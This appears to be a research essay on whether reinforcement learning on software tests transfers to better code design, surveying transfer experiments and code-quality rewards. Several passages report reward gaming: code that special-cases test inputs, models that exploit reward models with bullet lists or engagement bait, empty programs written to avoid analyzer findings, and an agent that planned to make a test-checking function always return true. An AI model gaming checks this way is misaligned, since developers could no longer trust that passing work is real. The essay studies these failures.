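The reward must also reach the attempt that created the structure. If the model writes the booking system in one training task and a separate task asks for a second branch, a bad design makes the second task harder, but only the second attempt is penalized. Training on isolated bug fixes therefore encourages maintainable code much less than training on long projects, where the model has to build on its earlier decisions. A developer who adds five changes specifically to encourage good structure is rewarding design directly, even though a program does the marking. If the changes are just part of a long coding task, the improvement in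 structure is transfer.

The formula also assumes that pass rates stay fixed, but successful training changes them. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as the weight of the drift penalty shrinks towards zero, the ideal result is the base model with its failing outputs removed and the relative odds of its passing outputs unchanged. In the second case, that would raise the structured share from 25% to 37.5% and no further. The simplified model behind the formula would keep moving towards 100%, because writing structured programs is its only way to succeed more often. A real model can also learn to make its tangled programs pass. Once nearly everything passes, structure is barely correlated with passing, so further training does little to raise the structured share.

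### Habits, representations and self-checking

Structure is a simple label in the formula, but the working habits Toner mentions may improve both a program's correctness and its design. A model that lists the parts of the booking system before writing code is more likely to handle every case in the tests and to notice that cancellation and rescheduling need the same rule. If planning correlates with passing, training will encourage planning, and structure will improve as a side effect.

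Some evidence suggests that such habits carry over between checkable tasks. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on grade-school questions and nearly doubled its accuracy on harder ones. They interpret the gain as a result of reinforcing correct reasoning behaviour, since such easy questions could hardly have taught the model new mathematics. The result depended on the prompt format. With another format, training on too narrow a set of questions led to worse results.

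Yin and colleagues found that rewarding a model for correct mathematics answers raised its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by 24.4 points, although the training prompts contained almost no programming. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised the score by nearly as much, 23.8 points, so the gain may reflect general habits that many kinds of reward bring out.

A pass-or-fail reward could also change design habits through shared internal representations, though this effect is harder to observe. The same parts of a network may help the model detect duplicate functions whether it is looking for a bug or organising a program, so strengthening them for one purpose could help with the other. Soubki and colleagues' equation also covers internal traits, but their meaning can shift as the model changes, which makes them harder to track. But the reward can instead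 strengthen shared representations that help the model pass tests and make its designs worse.

A model that gets better at checking its own work might also improve its designs. It could draft the calendar page, notice that the cancel button is hard to find, and move it. However, Liu and colleagues found that nearly all the base models they examined already produced phrases such as "wait" and "let's check" before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, produced more of these phrases, but they were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. A model rewarded for passing tests also learns to look only for problems that make tests fail.

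### Pressures against good design

The most common obstacle is probably that the verifier gives every passing program the same reward. Dymetman argues that real training, unlike the ideal case, tends to concentrate on a small number of passing outputs. For the booking system, the code in those outputs could be tidy or tangled. Since the test passes both, the model may end up strongly favoring one style for no good reason.

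In its original form, GRPO also has a length bias, because it divides each attempt's effect by the number of tokens in the attempt. With the advantage of −0.77 from the earlier example, a failing attempt of 200 tokens receives a penalty of about 0.0039 per token, and one of 2,000 tokens receives a tenth of that. Long failures are therefore discouraged less per token than short ones. Among passing attempts, the division favours short ones, since each of their tokens gets a larger boost.

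Liu and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer under GRPO even when the reward had almost stopped improving. Wrong answers became much shorter with their variant, Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that training on both correct and incorrect attempts produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. The bias should be worst on hard tasks, where most attempts fail, and *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that responses are pushed to be longer on such tasks. Some newer algorithms reduce the bias, such as DAPO, which weights every token equally across all the responses, according to *λ-GRPO* (2025).

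It is unclear whether any of this makes software worse. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on improving generated code, Kadam (2026) considers the bias a plausible cause of verbose code but notes that nobody has directly studied its effect on code quality. The extra tokens may all go into the reasoning that usually accompanies a program. The preference for brevity among passing attempts could help by discouraging needless code, or it could penalise useful comments and descriptive names.

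Special-casing of tests is a more serious problem. A program special-cases a test when it recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer without solving the general problem. The booking function might reject a double booking at ten o'clock, the time used in the test, but accept one at eleven. By the correlation argument, special-casing can spread quickly. Suppose 1% of attempts special-case the tests and always pass, while the others pass 40% of the time. If each round kept only the passing attempts and the next round reproduced their mix, special-casing would account for about half of all attempts after five rounds. Hidden or varied tests would make special-casing fail more often, reducing or reversing its advantage. Rewarding code quality with an automated score is not a complete remedy, because models can game those scores too, as Kadam notes.

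Pass-or-fail rewards may also discourage a model from asking about requirements. If the model asks the clinic manager about refunds and the verifier accepts only a finished program, the question earns zero, the same as a wrong program, while a guess has a chance of passing. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared two DeepSeek models on factual questions. The one trained by reinforcement learning left 81 questions unattempted, while the other left 480. The first model was also more accurate on the questions both attempted, so it was not simply guessing more recklessly. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples also sharply reduced abstention in other models, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause. A developer could avoid the problem by letting the model question a simulated client before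 the tests run.

### Does RLVR add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR adds abilities or only elicits those the model already has. *DeepSeekMath* gave early evidence that it only elicits them. Reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer correct more often, but it did not raise pass@k.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) made the argument on a larger scale, with several model families and training algorithms. It reports that every reasoning path in the trained models was already present in their base models, and that the trained models could no longer solve some problems that the base models could.

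Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose, in a made-up example with two problems, that training raises the success rate on the first from 30% to 90% and lowers it on the second from 2% to 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves the first almost certainly and the second about 92% of the time, for an average of 96%. The trained model also solves the first almost certainly but never solves the second, so its average is 50%.

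*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out a reason to expect this limit. If no attempt at a problem succeeds, the algorithm has no successful reasoning to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the problems that most require a new ability. The paper argues that a curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of training tasks, can take a model past this limit.

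Other researchers have questioned how general the 2025 result is, and Tu and colleagues review several of their replies. One group trained for much longer, with a drift penalty and periodic resets, and reported solutions that sampling the base model did not find. Another added a reward for unlikely correct answers, because GRPO tends to reinforce answers that are already common, and got better theorem-proving results when the model had many attempts. A third counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also valid, since a base model with enough attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. It often found larger gains from RLVR this way than by scoring answers alone.

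Yin and colleagues' models also beat their base model at every number of attempts tested, up to 32, on problems from the AIME mathematics contest. The base model might catch up with more attempts, which weakens this evidence. Tu and colleagues also warn that some reports compare a trained model's results over many samples with a base model's over a few. Several well-known gains shrank or disappeared when both models got the same sampling budget.

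The dispute may be partly about what counts as new. Suppose a good program depends on ten independent decisions, and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will get all ten right about once in ten million attempts, so no realistic pass@k test would find the program. If training on easier tasks raises each rate to 90%, the model will get all ten right 35% of the time. The base model could already get each decision right some of the time, but for users, the trained model can do something new. The current evidence seems to fit this picture fairly well. Short training on a fixed set of problems mostly improves reliability, while longer or better-planned training can sometimes produce combinations that the base model almost never would.

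### What the dispute means for design

If RLVR only elicits abilities a model already has, training on tests will bring out good designs only where they also help programs pass. In mathematics, the verifier picks out the one correct solution among many failures, and training makes it common, whereas tests can't distinguish an excellent login page from the many others that work. RLVR's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it also elicits good judgement about interfaces.

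If RLVR can add abilities, it should first add those that help with the tasks developers reward. Long software projects may reward new ways of organising a program, because a poorly organised one will eventually fail the tests. Interface design would benefit less, since a confusing calendar page can keep passing its tests indefinitely. So whether or not RLVR can add abilities, it is more likely to improve architecture than visual taste.

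Pretraining matters in both cases. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely improved a small Llama model's mathematics until they trained it on more mathematical text. A model that has read little about software architecture may similarly gain little from tests that reward good architecture.

Elicitation is also harder to test for in design than in mathematics, because somebody has to choose the base model's best calendar page before comparing it with the trained model's usual one. Designers often disagree, so a different panel might reach a different conclusion about how well the base model can design.

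## Controlled experiments on transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks

Yin and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one with four copies of a model, but with everyday chat instead of software design. They used reinforcement learning to train several copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters. They varied the training prompts and the source of the reward, and kept almost everything else the same.

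Each copy went through 5,000 prompts 15 times. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from many fields (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Either a verifier compared the final answer with a reference, or a reward model scored the whole reply. Chat requests have no reference answer, so only the reward model could score replies to them.

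Yin and colleagues measured chat quality with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges replies against those of a version of GPT-4. Both scores are win rates, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for reply length. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
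|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many fields, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many fields, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

These figures are enough to calculate a transfer ratio, with chat quality in place of design quality and the base model as the copy that received neither reward. For RLVR on mathematics, compared with direct training on chat, it is:

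AlpacaEval 2: (29.9 − 4.3) ÷ (61.2 − 4.3) ≈ 0.45

Arena-Hard: (64.2 − 26.5) ÷ (79.4 − 26.5) ≈ 0.71

On the face of it, practice at mathematics produced about half to three-quarters of the improvement in chat that direct training did.

Transfer in the opposite direction was at least as strong. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics, but chat training raised MATH500 by 7.6 points, or 0.93 times the 8.2-point gain from RLVR on mathematics. On the harder AIME contest problems, the ratio was about 0.6. On code, chat training did about as well as RLVR on HumanEval but worse on MBPP, another set of short programming problems, where it gained 12.3 points compared with 17.0 for RLVR. Some of the improvement on code may have come from direct practice, since 24% of the chat prompts were about technology and computing.

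Training on people's preferences can also improve performance on tests. So if a newly released model is better at both passing tests and designing software, training on tests may not be what improved its designs.

### What the prompts leave open

Replacing the verifier with a reward model improved chat scores only slightly when the prompts were mathematics problems, by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. On questions from many fields, the same change added 12.7 and 7.8 points. Switching from mathematics to chat prompts while keeping the reward model added 26.9 and 13.6 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward matters mainly when replies to a prompt can differ in more than the final answer.

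If software works the same way, a reward for design would have less effect on short contest problems, which involve few design decisions, than on whole applications like the clinic's booking system.

More practice on checkable tasks did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model, was trained with a verifier on prompts from many fields, 46 times as many as the 5,000 used for the copies trained with a verifier. It scored about the same as those copies, with 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. The copy trained on mathematics reached 27.2 on AlpacaEval 2 after five passes through its prompts and gained only 2.7 more points in the next ten. The copy trained on chat rose from 42.4 to 61.2 over the same ten passes, so the transfer ratio fell from 0.60 to 0.45. The mathematics copy's early jump and plateau fit the elicitation explanation.

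The experiment is also a small test of Toner's guess that training on checkable tasks lets a model learn other skills from far fewer examples. One copy of the model trained on equal shares of mathematics, graded by a verifier, and chat, graded by a reward model. It scored 46.5 on AlpacaEval 2, while a copy trained only on chat, with about the same number of chat replies, scored 46.4, so the mathematics apparently added nothing. Training on mathematics first and then on all 5,000 chat prompts gave 48.8, well below the 61.2 from those prompts alone, though the Arena-Hard score was slightly higher, at 80.3. None of this supports Toner's guess, but the test is weak because she had in mind much larger models and much more training.

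The result is fairly robust. When Yin and colleagues repeated one training run, the two chat scores changed by 1.5 points or less. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base gave ratios of 0.43 and 0.59. Two smaller reward models produced less improvement on AlpacaEval 2, which would raise the ratio for that benchmark from 0.45 to about 0.52.

A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores on AlpacaEval 2: 8.9 for the copy trained on mathematics and 21.9 for the one trained on chat. It did not score the base model, but the ratio of the two gains can't exceed 0.41 (8.9 ÷ 21.9), which is what it would be if the base model had scored zero.

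### Learning to answer at all

A base model often fails to end its replies. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's replies ran to the 4,096-token limit. After RLVR on mathematics, only 3.2% did. A judge will usually prefer GPT-4's answer to a reply cut off at the limit, so any training that teaches a model to finish its answers will raise its chat score, even if the model's judgement is no better.

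Format had a large effect on the coding scores too. The 8B base model often wrote the codes for line breaks and tabs as literal characters, so its programs would not run. When Yin and colleagues converted these before marking, the model's MBPP score rose from 9.8 to 43.1. The 4B model's HumanEval score fell from 58.5 to 7.3 after one pass of RLVR on mathematics, then reached 81.1 after five passes. The model is very unlikely to have forgotten how to program and then relearned it from mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each copy learned the format for replies.

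More of the improvement in mathematics came from better reasoning. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of problems to about 20%, and format errors were rare both before and after training.

A better test of transfer starts with a model that can already hold a conversation. Yin and colleagues repeated four of their training runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. RLVR on mathematics raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.8 to 23.3 and on Arena-Hard from 26.0 to 27.2. Chat training raised the same two scores to 35.1 and 45.9.

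| Starting model | Ratio on AlpacaEval 2 | Ratio on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The gain of 1.2 points on Arena-Hard could easily be chance, and RLVR on questions from many fields lowered that score by 1.0. RLVR on mathematics raised HumanEval by only 1.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the Qwen base model. Much of the apparent transfer in the Qwen models therefore probably came just from learning to give a usable answer.

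There are two reasons not to dismiss the Qwen results entirely. First, RLVR barely improved the Llama model's mathematics either, by 3.2 points on MATH500, so the model had little new skill to transfer. Second, learning the form of a conversation does not by itself produce good replies. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen base model on 5,000 example conversations, its Arena-Hard score fell from 26.5 to 12.6, perhaps because the examples were poor.

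Still, the Llama run is closer to how developers work, since they often apply RLVR to a model that can already follow instructions. For such a model, a ratio between 0 and 0.2 seems a better guess than one near 0.5, though that guess is based on a single small model.

These models have at most eight billion parameters. They wrote single replies without a separate thinking stage and could not use tools, run a program or return to their work later. A model building the clinic's booking system would have a thinking stage and would do all three.

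### Thinking before answering

RLVR often trains a model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether this reasoning helps with open-ended requests when a reward model scores the result. They call the method reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). They trained pairs of models on about 7,500 chat prompts, and only one model in each pair reasoned before it replied.

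In all six pairs trained with GRPO, the model that reasoned scored higher, by 3.3 to 8.2 points on the average of three chat benchmarks. The largest difference was for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 44.0 with reasoning and 35.8 without. After training, this model tended to list the constraints in a request, group related ideas and return to earlier parts of its plan. Those habits would help in working out what a clinic manager wants.

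Four models trained to reason about mathematics scored much lower than the RLMT models on an average of three chat benchmarks and one creative writing benchmark (8.2 to 37.4, compared with 42.4 to 54.1). Bhaskar and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning learned through RLVR transfers poorly to open-ended tasks. But some of the mathematics models had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, and training budgets differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLVR. A fairer conclusion is that reasoning can help with open-ended work, but that models may need a reward for such work to learn to reason in a useful way.

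The quality of the reward model mattered even more than reasoning. With a weaker reward model, one of the reasoning models scored 14.8 on the chat benchmarks instead of 35.4. A direct reward this weak would inflate a transfer ratio, and the risk is especially high for interfaces because designers disagree so much about them. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that models gamed the reward model. Those without reasoning exploited surface features such as bullet lists, while those with reasoning used subtler tricks such as engagement bait.

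### Transfer between checkable domains

Other experiments tested whether RLVR in one domain helps with other tasks that have definite answers. The results were mixed, even though this is an easier form of transfer.

Hu et al. used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 public models with the models they were trained from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other domains. The 3.2-point drop depends heavily on four models, three that lost more than 23 points and one that gained 24. The other 14 lost about 0.3 points on average.

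Transfer depended on the domain being tested. Models trained on code, mathematics or both improved by 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 points on knowledge-heavy tasks in areas such as medicine, law and finance.

Hu et al. then trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one each on mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy questions, using 40,000 problems per copy. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, although it improved at code. The copy trained on code got worse at knowledge-heavy questions. In a fourth run, a small Llama model trained on mathematics gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, so some transfer outside the training domain is possible.

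Unsurprisingly, practice at mathematics doesn't teach a model about medicine or contract law. Software design also depends on knowledge, but a base model has already read a great deal about it. The gap between gains inside and outside the training domain widened as training continued, which is a more relevant warning for software design.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 public models trained to reason. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved correspondingly at other tasks. To measure this, they defined a Transferability Index:

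index = 100 × average relative gain on other tasks ÷ average relative gain on mathematics

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the original score. Like Leech's measure of spillover, the index involves no comparison with direct training, so it isn't a transfer ratio.

The models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. To check that the training method was responsible, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for correct answers, while others imitated solutions written by a larger model. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, the index was +29 for the reinforcement learning copy and −41 for the copy that imitated long chains of reasoning.

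Most of the +29 comes from one of the four benchmarks it averages, a test of conversational question answering called CoQA. The base model scored only 10.0 on CoQA, so the rise to 28.2 is a relative gain of 182%, while the gains on the other three benchmarks were between 1% and 14%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. The index of +80 for other reasoning tasks similarly depends on a planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The copies trained by imitation rose to almost 70 on that benchmark, so the base model may have scored low only because it gave its answers in the wrong form.

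The advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation is much clearer. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitating long chains of reasoning lowered it to 21.9. Imitation also lowered the score for following instructions from 69.2 to 42.3, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's token probabilities much less than imitation did, probably because it reinforces some of the model's own replies, whereas imitation pushes the model towards another model's style everywhere.

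### Learning from accepted code changes

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to repair software. Of the experiments in this section, this one has the training task most like a programmer's ordinary work. The model received a bug report and the relevant files and proposed a change. A program scored the change from 0 to 1 by how closely its text matched the change the project's developers had accepted, rather than by whether it passed tests. A reply in the wrong format scored −1.

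The abstract reports improvement on five other kinds of task, but the detailed results show it on only four. Scores for library use did not change on either benchmark. The largest gains were in predicting what code does, where scores rose from 60.5 to 71.6 and from 61.9 to 75.5. Scores on short programming problems rose from 76.2 to 79.9, and those on general knowledge by only 0.3 points. Mathematics scores rose from 63.2 to 73.7, but most of that gain came from putting the answer in the required format. With more lenient marking, the gain was 2.8 points.

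A copy trained by supervised fine-tuning, starting from the same bug reports, did worse than the original model on several of these tasks. This agrees with the advantage Huan and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

The reward makes it harder to tell which of the competing explanations this experiment supports. Maintainers accept a change partly because it fits the existing code, so a model rewarded for matching accepted changes may also receive some reward for good structure. However, Wei and colleagues point out that the reward may discourage solutions that work equally well but look different, and these could include better designs.

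### From office work to code

The result closest to design comes from an experiment on agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, documents and web browsers. None was a software engineering task. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use, and a program then checked the resulting files against a list of criteria.

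The trained model also did better at software engineering. Its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks a model to resolve problems in real software projects, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks. If the SWE-Bench Pro scores cover the 731 tasks that Mehta and colleagues used to compare the models' behaviour, the trained model solved about 42 more of them, a larger gain than chance differences between tasks would usually produce. But the researchers trained the model only once, so they can't say how much the result would vary between training runs.

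The trained model ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts at those 731 tasks, compared with 37.5% before training, and it reread the same information less often. The average number of lines it added fell from 415.5 to 111.7.

Some of the examples are directly about code structure. In one project, the original model wrote new filtering code in several places, while the trained model used suitable functions that already existed. In another, the original model wrote its own check for valid names, while the trained model found and reused the project's central one. A model that reuses code this way would be less likely to copy the clinic's cancellation rule into a twelfth file.

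These examples show what kind of change is possible, but not how common it is. Mehta and colleagues concentrated on tasks that the original model failed and the trained one solved, and used another language model to help find the differences. The drop in added lines covers all the tasks, but an average can fall sharply if a few attempts stop producing huge files. Mehta and colleagues also note that a smaller code change isn't necessarily better.

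The cause is also uncertain. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, and Mehta and colleagues did not test the two stages separately. The model may have copied tidy working habits from Kimi K2.6. Weak attempts also earned some reward for using tools and finishing normally, so part of the improvement may come from the model doing those things more often. But the reward gave no credit for reuse or short changes, so if reinforcement learning produced those habits, they would be a clear case of transfer.

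In an earlier study, *Corecraft*, Mehta (2026) trained another open model in a simulated customer support department and raised its success rate on held-out tasks from 25.4% to 36.8%. But as Mehta and colleagues argue in the later paper, success on held-out tasks from the same environment is poor evidence of transfer, because those tasks share the environment's tools and style of grading.

### Why the results differ

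Differences between starting models seem to explain much of the disagreement. A model with low initial scores can improve a lot by finishing its replies or using the right format, and such gains count heavily in both Yin and colleagues' Qwen results and the Transferability Index. The gains are smaller when the model can already answer properly, as in Yin and colleagues' Llama run.

The training method also affects transfer. Training a model to imitate worked solutions often damages its other skills, and surveys of public models can group models trained this way with those trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the models Bhaskar and colleagues used to represent training on mathematics had learned by imitation, which may have made transfer look weaker than it is. But imitation does not always do harm, since Mehta and colleagues' model was also partly trained this way and still improved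 on all five external benchmarks.

The training tasks also differ in what they require. A contest problem supplies all the necessary information and requires one answer. The office tasks required the model to find information, keep track of several requirements and check its work, as a programmer does. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study of reinforcement learning for agents, supports this explanation. It found that transfer to other domains correlated strongly with how much information the training environment presented and how much planning it required. Results from mathematics may therefore underestimate how well training on long software projects would transfer.

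Finally, most of these experiments do not compare indirect with direct training. Wei and colleagues found that their model improved at mathematics after practising software repair, but they did not train another copy on mathematics with the same budget. Mehta and colleagues likewise did not train a copy on software engineering, so neither experiment yields a transfer ratio.

### From chat to software design

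Chat quality resembles design quality in some ways. Neither has a reference answer, and people's preferences set the standard for both. Both also involve choices about what to include and how to organise it, which a verifier does not measure.

But a judge can read a chat reply in a minute and needs far longer to assess an architecture. A person judging the clinic's calendar page has to look at it and try to book an appointment, whereas the chat benchmarks involve no images. A high chat score may also reflect correct facts, a complete answer or agreement with the judge's taste, none of which requires good judgement about software.

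The chat benchmarks also contain checkable tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues note that version 2 of Arena-Hard has a high proportion of mathematics and coding prompts. If the earlier version that Yin and colleagues used is similar, those prompts may be why the Qwen models' ratio was higher on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval 2. A model that improves at mathematics will win more comparisons on such prompts even if it doesn't improve at open-ended tasks.

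Using chat as a stand-in probably introduces a different error for each design skill. The chat ratios may be too low for architecture, because well-structured code can help a program pass its tests, especially in long projects, whereas a pleasant reply does not make a mathematics answer correct. They may be too high for interface judgement, because a model can transfer clear writing and careful reasoning to a chat reply, but neither skill reveals how a page will look. Turning requirements into software is probably closest to chat, since both depend on understanding what somebody wants, but the chat benchmarks mostly test a single reply and give little credit for asking a useful question.

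None of these experiments rewarded a model for passing software tests and then had people judge the structure of its code or the look of its interfaces.

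## Training experiments on code structure

In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) asked people to judge code from a model trained with reinforcement learning to pass software tests. They trained two copies of each of three small open models, which had one to three billion parameters. They rewarded one copy for passing tests and formatting its answers correctly. The other copy's reward also included a score for code quality. The training problems were 200 Python tasks that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the experiment, because standard programming exercises were too simple to separate good code from bad.

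### A quality score from automated checks

Static analyzers are programs that read code without running it and list possible faults. Robeyns and Aitchison combined several existing analyzers with checks of their own. The checks cover security, speed, reliability and maintainability. Under maintainability, they flag problems such as unused functions, tangled branching and missing documentation. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault. If W is the sum of the weights, the score is:

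quality = 1 ÷ (1 + W)

A program without findings scores 1. One low-severity finding, with a weight of 1, halves the score, and one critical finding cuts it to 0.09. The full reward is:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

The score has little to do with architecture. In the clinic booking system, the analyzers would flag a very long file or a function with too many arguments, but they could not measure whether the system was ready for a second branch of the clinic.

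| Model | Quality, tests only | Quality, tests and quality | Tests passed, tests only | Tests passed, tests and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

Measured quality rose in all three models, which is unsurprising because the same analyzers produced both the reward and the measurement. The human comparison is stronger evidence. Robeyns and Aitchison showed people 159 pairs of unlabeled solutions from the two Qwen copies, in random order, and asked which code was of higher quality. People chose the solution from the copy with the quality reward 78.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%), so rewarding quality directly evidently changed something that people value.

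What they valued is less clear. The preferred copy's test pass rate was also 12 points higher, so it may have won some comparisons because its code worked better. In one published example, the copy with the quality reward labels the types of its inputs, drops an unused import and handles empty input at the start. These improvements are useful but local, and a short function leaves little room for any other kind.

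Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that the quality reward did not harm correctness, but OLMo, the weakest model, passed fewer tests with it. One possible reason is that a model that rarely passes tests may earn reward more easily by avoiding findings than by solving the problem. Under the reward formula, a program that passes every test but has two low-severity findings earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.67. A correctly formatted answer with no code could earn 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.7, because the analyzers would have nothing to flag. The experiment was small, so chance could also explain a drop of this size.

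The comparison shows what a quality reward adds to a test reward, but not how the test reward alone affects code quality. The Qwen model scored 0.766 for quality after training on tests alone, which would be an improvement if it had scored 0.70 before training but a decline if it had scored 0.80. Calculating a transfer ratio requires that starting score, as well as a copy of the model rewarded only for quality.

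### What happens when quality is the only reward

Kadam describes REAL, a method that rewards code for being correct as well as secure and maintainable. Its developers combined these rewards because a model rewarded only for security and maintainability learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. An empty booking system would score well on both because it contains no repeated cancellation rule and no security holes for an analyzer to find.

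In the studies Kadam reviewed, every reinforcement learning method that avoided this collapse combined the quality score with a reward for correctness. This protects only partially, because a program that special-cases its tests counts as correct even though nobody could maintain it. Kadam also cites a training run on a frontier model in which an agent planned to get past the tests by making the checking function always return true.

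Different quality rewards also bias the length of code in different directions. Rewards learned from people's preferences tend to favour longer answers, and a model judge grading readability could have the same bias. Analyzers favour short programs, which have fewer lines to flag. Kadam found no study of code that controlled for the effect of length on a judge's readability reward.

Many studies would not detect such distortions, because they measure success with the same tool that supplied the training signal. REAL's evaluation uses the same detectors as its reward. For CodeUltraFeedback, a dataset of coding preferences, the model judge that labelled the training data also graded the results. Robeyns and Aitchison's blind comparison is valuable because its human judges did not contribute to the reward.

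### Why transfer to code structure is mostly untested

Kadam's review covers 628 studies, of which 124 use training to improve some quality of generated code. The rest include studies that change only the prompt or add a repair step. Among the training studies, 114 also measured whether the code was correct, but only 15 measured a quality they had not targeted. Across all 628 studies, 70 measured a quality they had not targeted.

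A study that measures only correctness and the quality targeted in training cannot detect transfer to other qualities. For example, if a researcher trained a model to write faster programs and reported only speed and correctness, the results would not show whether the model had also started to split its programs into clearer parts or cram everything into one function.

Even the 15 studies with a broader evaluation may not isolate the effect of tests. The review covers work that aims at readability, speed or security, so its models usually have some training signal besides correctness. A study of security training might show that safer code is also easier to read, but this would be transfer from security to readability. Most of the studies target speed or security, and only a minority target readability and maintainability.

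Measuring code structure would often take little extra work. Researchers who train models to pass tests already generate thousands of programs to calculate pass rates, and they could run an analyzer on the same programs or ask engineers to compare a sample. Few researchers have looked for transfer to code structure, so the lack of results showing it is weak evidence against it.

### Training compared with repeated sampling

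Kadam also ran new experiments, with *best-of-n sampling* as the main baseline. In this method, the model writes n programs for the same task and a ranker keeps one, without any change to the model. Kadam's ranker first discards programs that fail the example tests in the prompt, then picks the remaining program with the fewest analyzer findings, weighted by importance.

Repeated sampling can improve results a great deal. If 30% of a model's programs are tidy, the chance that at least one of four is tidy is 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%. A technique that calls the model four times should therefore have to beat the best of four ordinary attempts, because its advantage over a single attempt could come from the extra calls alone.

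Best-of-n is also a good baseline for training because it helps separate new abilities from elicitation. When the original and trained models both get four attempts and the same ranker, most of the benefit of elicitation disappears. The comparison understates the value of training in one respect, because sampling takes extra compute every time someone uses the model, whereas a trained model can write better code in a single attempt.

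Kadam trained two open Google models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B, with three methods. Supervised fine-tuning used solutions that passed the tests and had no analyzer findings. Direct preference optimisation used pairs of passing solutions and taught the model to prefer the one with fewer findings. GRPO rewarded the model for passing the tests without findings, and it reduced findings the most. In the table, complexity is a score for how hard a function's logic is to follow. The judge is Claude Opus 5.5, and its judgments are adjusted for code length.

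| Model and method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Complexity | Judge's score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, one attempt | 26.5 | 9.83 | 3.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B, best of four | 19.2 | 8.86 | 4.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B, GRPO and best of four | 12.9 | 8.39 | 4.51 |
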